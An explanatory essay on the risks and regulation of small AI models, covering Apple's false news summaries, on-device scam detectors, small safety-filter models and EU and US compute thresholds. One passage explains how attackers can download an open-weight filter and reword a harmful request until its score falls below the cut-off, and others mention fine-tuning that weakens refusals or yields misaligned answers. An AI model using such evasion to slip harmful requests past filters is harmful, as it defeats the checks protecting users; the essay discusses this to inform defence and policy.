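In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that combined several notifications from one app into a short summary. In December, a summary of BBC News alerts on iPhones falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the US insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate. Another said Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the New York Times had reported only a warrant for his arrest. In January 2025 a summary announced that Luke Littler had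 won the world darts championship before the final was played.

The feature ran on Apple's small on-device model, which had about 3 billion parameters at the time. Apple had fine-tuned its models for tasks that included summarising notifications. According to the company's 2024 description of the system, the training examples were summaries written by larger models on its servers, with the poor ones filtered out. The small model was therefore using a distilled skill for a narrow task, and its input included the text it had to summarise.

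Even so, the case doesn't show that size caused the errors. News alerts are a few words long and leave out context that readers already know, and summarizing several in one line removes more. A larger model might have done better, but Apple hasn't published a comparison on the alerts that went wrong.

The presentation made the errors more harmful. Each false summary appeared with the icon of the news app whose alerts it condensed, so readers had good reason to think the news organisation had written it. The BBC complained to Apple in mid-December. In January Apple first promised to label summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps. iOS 18.3 brought the suspension to the general public on 27 January 2025, about six weeks after the complaint, and put the remaining summaries in italics. Apple spent much of those six weeks deciding what to do, so the delay doesn't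 show how fast a company could withdraw an on-device feature.

Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, released in September 2025, as an optional feature with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. In the expected-harm sum, making them optional reduces the number of uses, and the warning reduces the chance that someone believes an error. The model has also changed, but Apple hasn't said how often the new one gets a news alert wrong.

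### Checking which model was responsible

Some cheap products that give bad answers run on large models. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual subjects. The bear used GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's flagship models, over the internet. The more likely fault was putting a general chatbot made for adults into a toy without adequate limits. After the report, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, which it couldn't have done if the model had been stored inside the bear instead of running on OpenAI's servers.

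Product names can also hide differences between models. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the phone-call feature runs on Gemini Nano on the Pixel 9 and later phones, but on other machine-learning models on older ones. In October 2026 Google announced a feature for text messages, also called Scam Detection. According to InternetUA's *Gemini тепер розпізнаватиме шахрайські повідомлення на Android* (2026), it sends messages to Google's most advanced Gemini models in a protected part of the company's cloud, while Gemini Nano checks links on the phone. A complaint that Scam Detection missed a fraud could therefore be about Gemini Nano, another machine-learning model, or one of Google's most advanced models.

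The same caution applies to newer features. In *Gemini Intelligence*, Thirumalai (2026) announced in November that Google was extending this group of features to more phones, including the Pixel 10. A user can't tell from a brand name like this whether a particular answer came from the phone or a data centre.

### Small models that guard larger ones

Companies use some small models only to check what goes into a larger model and what comes out. The filter has to read every message, so a cheap one saves a lot of money. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, describes an open-weight filter with 3 billion parameters that fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

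Many filters learn a fixed list of forbidden categories. Shieldstral instead takes a question written by the company that uses it, such as whether a message promotes physical violence, along with the text or image to judge. It produces raw scores for "yes" and "no", and the software converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

safety score = exp(yes) / [exp(yes) + exp(no)]

For example, if the raw scores were 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the result would be about 0.73. The filter would flag the message at a cut-off of 0.5, which Mistral used in its tests, but not at 0.8. A lower cut-off catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

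Mistral taught its small filter model fine distinctions by having a language model rewrite safe text so that it broke one rule but not a very similar one. The company reports that the filter matches or beats open filters up to seven times its size. The technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), found that the base model never flagged a violation before it was trained as a filter, so a small general-purpose model needs training before it can serve as one.

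Results from another family of filters also suggest that size matters little for this job. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) gives average scores on four text tests of 83.0% for a 2-billion-parameter filter, 82.1% for one with 4 billion and 83.7% for one with 8 billion. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking messages that the filter flags):

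F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 83% could mean that precision and recall are both 83%, in which case the filter would miss 17 of every 100 harmful messages. The effect depends on the larger model behind the filter. If that model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and the two fail independently, then 1.7% of harmful requests succeed. But the same disguised wording may get past both. In the worst case, the filter misses every request that the larger model would comply with, and 10% succeed, as if there were no filter. Testing the filter and the model separately wouldn't reveal this overlap.

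Attackers can also practise on a popular open-weight filter, much as they can on a phone's scam detector. They can download it and rewrite a request until the score drops below 0.5. Shieldstral's flexible design may make this a little harder, because attackers would have to guess the question and cut-off that a particular company uses. Companies can reduce the risk further by using two filters trained on different data, and by not relying on either to replace the larger model's own refusals.

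### Jobs that suit a small local model

Scam detection in encrypted chats is a good example, because a cloud service can't read those messages. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is working with Google on a Gemma model for Android phones that looks for signs of manipulation in conversations. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) explains that the messages stay on the phone. The training data is local so that the model can recognise people who impersonate Singapore's banks and officials, according to *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* (Siew, 2026).

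Singaporeans have lost more than S$4 billion to scams since 2019, according to Post Today's *สิงค์โปร์จับมือ Google พัฒนาโมเดล AI ตรวจจับสแกมเมอร์ผ่านข้อความ* (2026). The Thai news site reports that the scam detector is 89% accurate and has been available since 14 October. Siew, reporting from Singapore that day, described it as still in development. That is probably right, so there is no evidence yet of how many scams it stops.

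An accuracy of 89% could produce mostly correct or mostly false warnings, depending on how many of the messages the model checks are scams. Suppose the model catches 89% of scams and correctly clears 89% of ordinary chats. If one chat in 1,000 is a scam, then among 100,000 chats it would raise 89 correct warnings and about 11,000 false ones. But Post Today describes a first stage that picks out suspicious messages before the model checks them. If one in five of those is a scam, the model would raise 178 correct warnings and 88 false ones for every 1,000 it checks. The first stage would also miss some scams. GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* describes a constantly changing balance between false alarms, which make people lose trust in the system, and too much caution about raising warnings, which lets real scams through.

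Small models also help where the internet is slow or absent. RxScanner is a handheld device that spots counterfeit medicines by shining infrared light on a tablet and comparing the result with a database. Antipov recounts that when its founder, Adebayo Alonge, was preparing to demonstrate it in Cape Town in 2019, each check had to go to a data centre 14,000 kilometres away and took more than five minutes. His engineers took two hours to shrink the model so that it could run on an Android phone, and a later version of the product used the same approach. Because RxScanner analyses light rather than language, its accuracy does not show how well a small chatbot would answer questions about medicines.

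Language models can work in places like this too. Marcelo Rovai, a professor at the Federal University of Itajubá in Brazil, ran one on a $50 circuit board that used sensor data to look for pools of water where mosquitoes might breed. The whole system drew about three watts, which a small solar panel can supply. Without small models, people in such places may have no AI at all. Antipov cites World Bank figures showing that 0.7% of internet users in the poorest countries used ChatGPT, compared with about a quarter in the richest.

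Local models still need reliable power and an occasional connection for updates, according to *Why Small AI Models Could Power Health Care Where Big Tech Cannot* (Alonge, 2026). Without updates, a medicine scanner won't have the profiles of newly approved drugs, and a scam detector will still be checking for last year's scams.

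## Which laws and company frameworks apply to a small model?

Many small language models fall under the EU's AI Act, but for most of them the Act requires only paperwork, not safety tests. Developers must assess severe risks only for models trained with far more compute, both in the EU and in California and New York, the two US states with frontier-model laws. Laws on risky uses, defective products and misleading advertising apply to models of any size. Leading AI companies' frameworks focus on severe dangers and set no limit on how often a model may be wrong.

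### Two compute tests in the EU

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", which is roughly a model that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The legal definition sets no compute threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. The Commission expects a model to qualify if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. It chose this figure because training a model with 1 billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

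The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't meet the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could meet it below 10²³. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that pass the test and another 126 that might.

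According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation must include the results of the provider's own evaluations, but there is no minimum score for accuracy or for refusing harmful requests.

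Providers of free, open-source models need only the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let anyone use them without charge. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users doesn't qualify. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence therefore appears not to qualify, because it requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but Llama 3.1 8B and other models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

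The EU AI Act's duties that resemble a frontier safety framework apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can try to prove otherwise.

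The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) include test results, the tools the model can use and the number of registered end-users. Another criterion is high impact on the EU market, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A small model that a phone maker offers to app developers might easily reach that number.

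However, wide reach alone may not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also lets the Commission designate a model whose *impact* is equivalent, so the Commission could try to designate a weak model that millions of people use. The provider could reply that such a model can't pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The guidelines don't resolve this.

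### What a student model inherits

According to the Commission, how much of the teacher's computation counts towards a distilled student's total depends on the threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the student's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it must also count the computation used to generate training text, including text it later discards, unless the text is publicly available. It doesn't have to count the teacher's own training for either threshold.

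The amount added is usually small. In Thinking Machines' experiment, generating the answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. But it could be very large for a student trained entirely on private synthetic text. The usual estimates of two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it imply:

total ≈ (6 × student's parameters + 2 × teacher's parameters) × tokens

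For a student with 8 billion parameters, a teacher with 400 billion and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

(4.8 × 10¹⁰ + 8 × 10¹¹) × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The small model would be over the systemic-risk threshold, and the teacher would account for 94% of the total computation. If the provider published the synthetic text, the total would fall to 7.2 × 10²³. It is less clear what counts when the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which would seem to cover this case, but its examples don't mention it.

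A pruned model may be treated differently from a distilled one, because the Commission counts the computation behind any existing weights that a provider builds into a new model. On that reading, a small model pruned from a flagship that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train would be over the threshold from the start, while a model distilled from the same flagship but started with fresh weights could be far below it. The Commission also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company can't escape its duties by quantising its flagship and calling the result a new model.

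Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company trains all the parameters in the ordinary way, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so reaching that threshold would take a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that is 6 trillion. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 students on about 800,000 examples, which would have to average 7.5 million tokens each to reach that amount in one pass.

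The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the test that makes a modifier a provider. Even a modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the changes it made. The experiments on distillation showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals with much less training than the test requires, so a company could make a small model noticeably less safe without taking on any of a provider's duties.

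### California and New York

In the United States, the two main laws on frontier models set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers general models trained with more than that. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The law doesn't mention the compute a teacher model uses to generate training text for a student. A small model pruned from a flagship trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore count as a frontier model, but a separately trained student probably wouldn't.

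Under SB 53, anyone who develops a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. These duties apply only to frontier models, so even a large developer that publishes a framework for its flagship has no duties under the law for a small model that stays below 10²⁶ training operations.

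The framework must address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. Providing information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count.

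Small mistakes spread over millions of phones would almost never meet this definition. The hypothetical phone feature in the previous section did $100,000 of harm a day. At that rate, it would take more than 27 years to do $1 billion of harm, and even then the harm would not come from a single incident. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed if they do. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

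New York came close to covering distilled models explicitly. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed defined a frontier model as either a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, or a model distilled from one of these whose own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it.

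The amended act, signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms this, repealing the earlier article and replacing it with California's 10²⁶ definition, revenue test and account of catastrophic risk. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

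The dropped clause would have covered few models as small as those discussed here, and would have mattered more for larger models distilled from frontier models. Meta reported using 1.46 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 8B. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $4.4 million, below the limit even for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original bill also defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, which many small distilled models don't have. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, so a small firm that copied a frontier model cheaply would have had no duties under it.

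No federal law overrides these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In June 2026, Roll Call reported on a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After November's elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought Congress might pass a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

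### Where actual models fall

This table compares several models with the three thresholds, counting only each model's own training:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Above 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Above 10²⁶ (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 9 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10²² | No | No | No |
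| 600 million parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

The second and third rows are among the examples the Commission used to set its 10²³ test. The model with 600 million parameters meets the test, while a model more than six times its size doesn't, because the smaller one was trained on eleven times as much text.

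The number of training tokens a model needs to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by six times the model's parameter count. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 14 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B was trained on, and about 2,080 trillion to reach 10²⁶. A model with 1 billion parameters passes even the lowest threshold only after about 17 trillion tokens. A small model trained on ordinary text is therefore very unlikely to reach the thresholds that bring safety duties.

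### Rules that apply whatever the compute

The AI Act also regulates AI systems according to their use. A system that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" whatever the size of its model, and its provider must manage risks and meet standards for accuracy. These duties aren't in force yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products already covered by EU safety law.

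Transparency rules came sooner. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read, though the mark doesn't show whether the output is true. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user gives them. A company might argue that a feature for tidying up messages is exempt, but that would be harder to argue for a feature that writes a new summary.

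The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and failure to supply a needed safety update can count as a defect. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost by acting on a false summary, or free software supplied outside any commercial activity. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in May 2025, and the decision didn't depend on how much compute had gone into the model.

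Regulators can use consumer law against false claims about accuracy. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when testing put the figure at 53% for general content. Workado agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The same kind of law would apply to a scam detector or a medicine checker on a phone. But it concerns what a company promises, so a regulator has much weaker grounds to act if the company promises nothing about accuracy.

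Whether medical-device law applies to software depends mainly on the maker's intended purpose. Software sold to diagnose a disease generally needs approval or certification, even if it runs on a very small model. A general chatbot usually doesn't, even if someone asks it about a drug dose, because its maker hasn't presented it as a medical tool. Some state laws apply to particular kinds of product instead. California's SB 243, for instance, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, whichever model the chatbot uses.

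European data-protection law comes closest to a general rule against factual error, but it covers only facts about people. It requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb cited this requirement in a complaint to Norway's regulator, which alleged that ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of his children. The rule is harder to apply when a model generates the falsehood on the user's phone and the company never sees it.

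### How a model inside a product can slip through

The AI Act can still apply to a model built into a product. The Commission treats a company's own model as on the market once it is part of a product sold in the EU. If another company supplied the model from outside the EU, that supplier is normally the provider. But if the supplier has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the company that sells the product there takes over the provider's duties.

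The Act leaves gaps when a model is too narrow or took too little compute to count as general-purpose, and its use isn't on the high-risk list. Suppose a company trains a small model only to flag suspicious messages and builds it into 50 million phones. The model can't do a wide range of tasks, so it isn't general-purpose. It generates no text, so there is nothing to mark. Flagging scams for a phone's owner doesn't obviously belong in any of the high-risk fields. The company may then have no duty under the Act to measure how many scams the model misses, or to tell anyone when it stops working.

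If the company starts from an open-weight model like Gemma, Google is still responsible for Gemma's paperwork. The company wouldn't become a provider, because fine-tuning Gemma into a scam detector would take far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The rules would have covered Apple's false news alerts only slightly better. A model with 3 billion parameters passes the 10²³ threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, and Apple would then have had to document it. Today the summaries would probably also need a machine-readable mark. Neither duty would have required Apple to check how often the summaries were wrong or to withdraw them.

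### What the companies' own frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework can cover a small model that falls below any compute threshold, because companies decide what to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, applies to new releases that might plausibly reach one of its danger levels, such as distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI therefore doesn't exclude a model because of its size, but it has to notice the unexpected capability first.

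When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one, with about 120 billion parameters, for biology and hacking to imitate an attacker. It concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of the framework's "High" level. That is reasonable evidence about dangerous knowledge in the 20-billion-parameter model too, since the smaller model generally knows less. It is weaker evidence about refusals, which don't reliably improve or worsen with size.

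The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One trigger was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A cheaper and weaker member of the same family wouldn't normally require a full assessment. Anthropic nevertheless tested Claude Haiku 4.5 before releasing it in October 2025 and published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The tests suggested that Haiku posed only limited risks of helping with weapons, so Anthropic released it with lighter safeguards than the larger Sonnet 4.5.

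Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Google also tests some models well below the frontier. It used multiple-choice questions to measure how much the open-weight Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters by the end of 2025, knew about topics relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported that this knowledge was low. This test costs much less than a full assessment with human experts, and it may be enough for a model that gets most of the questions wrong.

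### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

A company can also decide that a model isn't a frontier model and publish less about it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two cheaper versions, mini and nano, to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. Yet OpenAI was advertising it as better at programming than GPT-4o, which had a system card.

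When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. OpenAI also opened a web page of safety test results, including GPT-4.1's. Heidecke's argument makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where a stronger model that passes the tests gives some assurance about a weaker one, but it works less well for other behaviour. Within days of the April release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code made it give misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same treatment. The experiment shows that a model behind the frontier can have safety problems of its own, although it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 behaves without that fine-tuning.

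SB 53 now requires a transparency report for some new models, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have required a report for it.

### Factual errors

None of the three companies' 2025 frameworks includes ordinary factual error among the dangers to test for. OpenAI's covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but only for models that could systematically change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations.

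Companies sometimes publish error rates voluntarily. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini gives their hallucination rates on PersonQA, a test that asks for facts about public figures. The rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that it had expected the smaller model to do worse. It released both models on the day it published the card, and its framework did not require it to lower either rate first.

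## Is training compute a poor filter for these risks, and what could replace it?

Training compute is a reasonable first filter for severe dangers that emerge at the frontier, as long as regulators keep the threshold up to date, but it is a poor filter for the everyday mistakes of a small model on millions of phones. The harm from those mistakes depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for. Rules based on the number of users, tests of each released version and incident reports would cover more of that harm.

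### Missed capabilities and missed harms

Some critics say compute thresholds can miss a dangerous capability that a developer achieves with little compute, for example if a small model learned to write working exploits. Others say thresholds miss harms that take no unusual capability, such as false news alerts or bad advice about medicines.

A lower threshold could cover more of the capable models, but it wouldn't help much with everyday harms. Suppose a phone maker puts a model on 100 million phones, and a student downloads the same model once. Both copies have the same training compute, so any compute threshold would cover both or neither. A threshold low enough to cover most small models would also cover many that hardly anyone uses.

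### The case for a compute threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as the best filter available for now, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Testing has to wait until there is a model to test.

Outsiders can also check training compute without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The company that rents out the chips would notice a job of that size.

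Compute also tracks capability. Models trained with more compute usually predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to do better on other tasks. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a threshold mostly affects developers who can afford to run safety tests.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute to choose which developers to question and which models to test. They want the safeguards a model needs to depend on the test results, not on compute. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and expect other laws to deal with part of that risk. They think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

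On this account, the rules leave out small models intentionally. This defence is sound for bioweapons and major cyberattacks, but for everyday harms it depends on other laws covering what these rules leave out, and they don't always do so. For example, the EU's AI Act may leave the hypothetical scam detector untested.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute indicates how much is at stake if a model fails, because they expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. This reasoning can fail for small models. Gemini Nano, for example, reaches so many phones because it is small enough to fit on them. They do suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models.

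### Should the threshold go up or down?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments have set will probably fail to reduce risk. In one of Hooker's examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023.

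The example is better evidence against judging models by size than against judging them by compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but its developer trained it on only 3.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Heim and Koessler respond to the general criticism of using compute by arguing that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

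But they would have to decide which way to adjust. The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year on Epoch AI's estimate, while Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, those rates lead in opposite directions:

| Years later | Threshold that tracks a fixed capability | Threshold that tracks the largest training runs |
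|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

If a threshold were lowered over time to keep covering the same capability, after three years it would be below the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, so it would cover many small models. That might be justified if the capability were dangerous. A threshold that tracked the largest training runs would give warning of new dangers but would do nothing about existing ones as they spread to models trained with less compute.

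A government that mainly wants early warning can set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture only about 14 to 16 a year. Hooker also favours thresholds that move with the field. The objection is therefore strong against a threshold fixed in law, but much weaker if regulators can change it.

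### What the compute total leaves out

Changing the compute threshold doesn't help if total training compute measures the wrong things. In 2025 Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind described three ways in which that total had become less informative. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now rely much more on other methods.

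One problem is that some training compute improves a model far more than the rest. OpenAI's o1 model was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. It scored 77% on hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%, though part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

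Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI found that by 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

A regulator could compensate with a safety margin. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A 20-fold margin would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁴, but it would also cover more harmless models. Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the threshold will be enough, because nobody understands well how the newer methods combine.

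Another problem is that the total leaves out distillation, generating synthetic training text and training the reward models that score a student's answers. Epoch AI's example of distillation is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pretraining budget, although that is far too little to push a model of this size over 10²⁵ FLOP.

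The EU's count includes the compute used to generate some synthetic text but not the compute used to train the teacher, so it understates what some students can do. Adding the teacher's training compute would overstate what most students can do. For example, training a student with 3 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If training its teacher took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the combined total would be about 235 times the student's own and would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, even if the student had learned only how to sort email from the teacher. Testing the student would be more informative than either total.

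The last problem is that a model can become more capable after training, when users give it tools such as web search or let it spend more computation on each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this extra computation could give a model trained below a threshold the abilities of one trained above it.

A simple case shows when this would work. Suppose a small model has a 5% chance of solving a programming problem on each independent attempt, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

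1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Without the test program, the user would have 50 answers, of which two or three would typically be right, and no way to tell which. If the task depends on a fact the model never learned, more attempts won't help. Extra computation can therefore help a small model find software flaws much more than it can help one recall an obscure laboratory technique.

No training compute threshold, however low, can account for what users do with a model later. Regulators could use a lower threshold to select models, then require developers to test them with good tools and many attempts. Compute would still serve as a first filter but would carry less weight in the final decision.

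### Anthropic's disclosure

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

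LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) linked to a post on X in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. So leaving out that training doesn't explain why the models stayed under 10²⁶. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most Claude models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

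This is a serious problem for the laws in California and New York, which set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic can release a model that advances the frontier without having to publish a transparency report under California's law. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but the law was meant to end the reliance on companies' goodwill.

An earlier warning came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

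The disclosure weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check compute. A cloud company can measure how much a customer uses, but public estimates of Claude's training compute were too high for months. Epoch AI had used such estimates to project that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, the true number will be lower.

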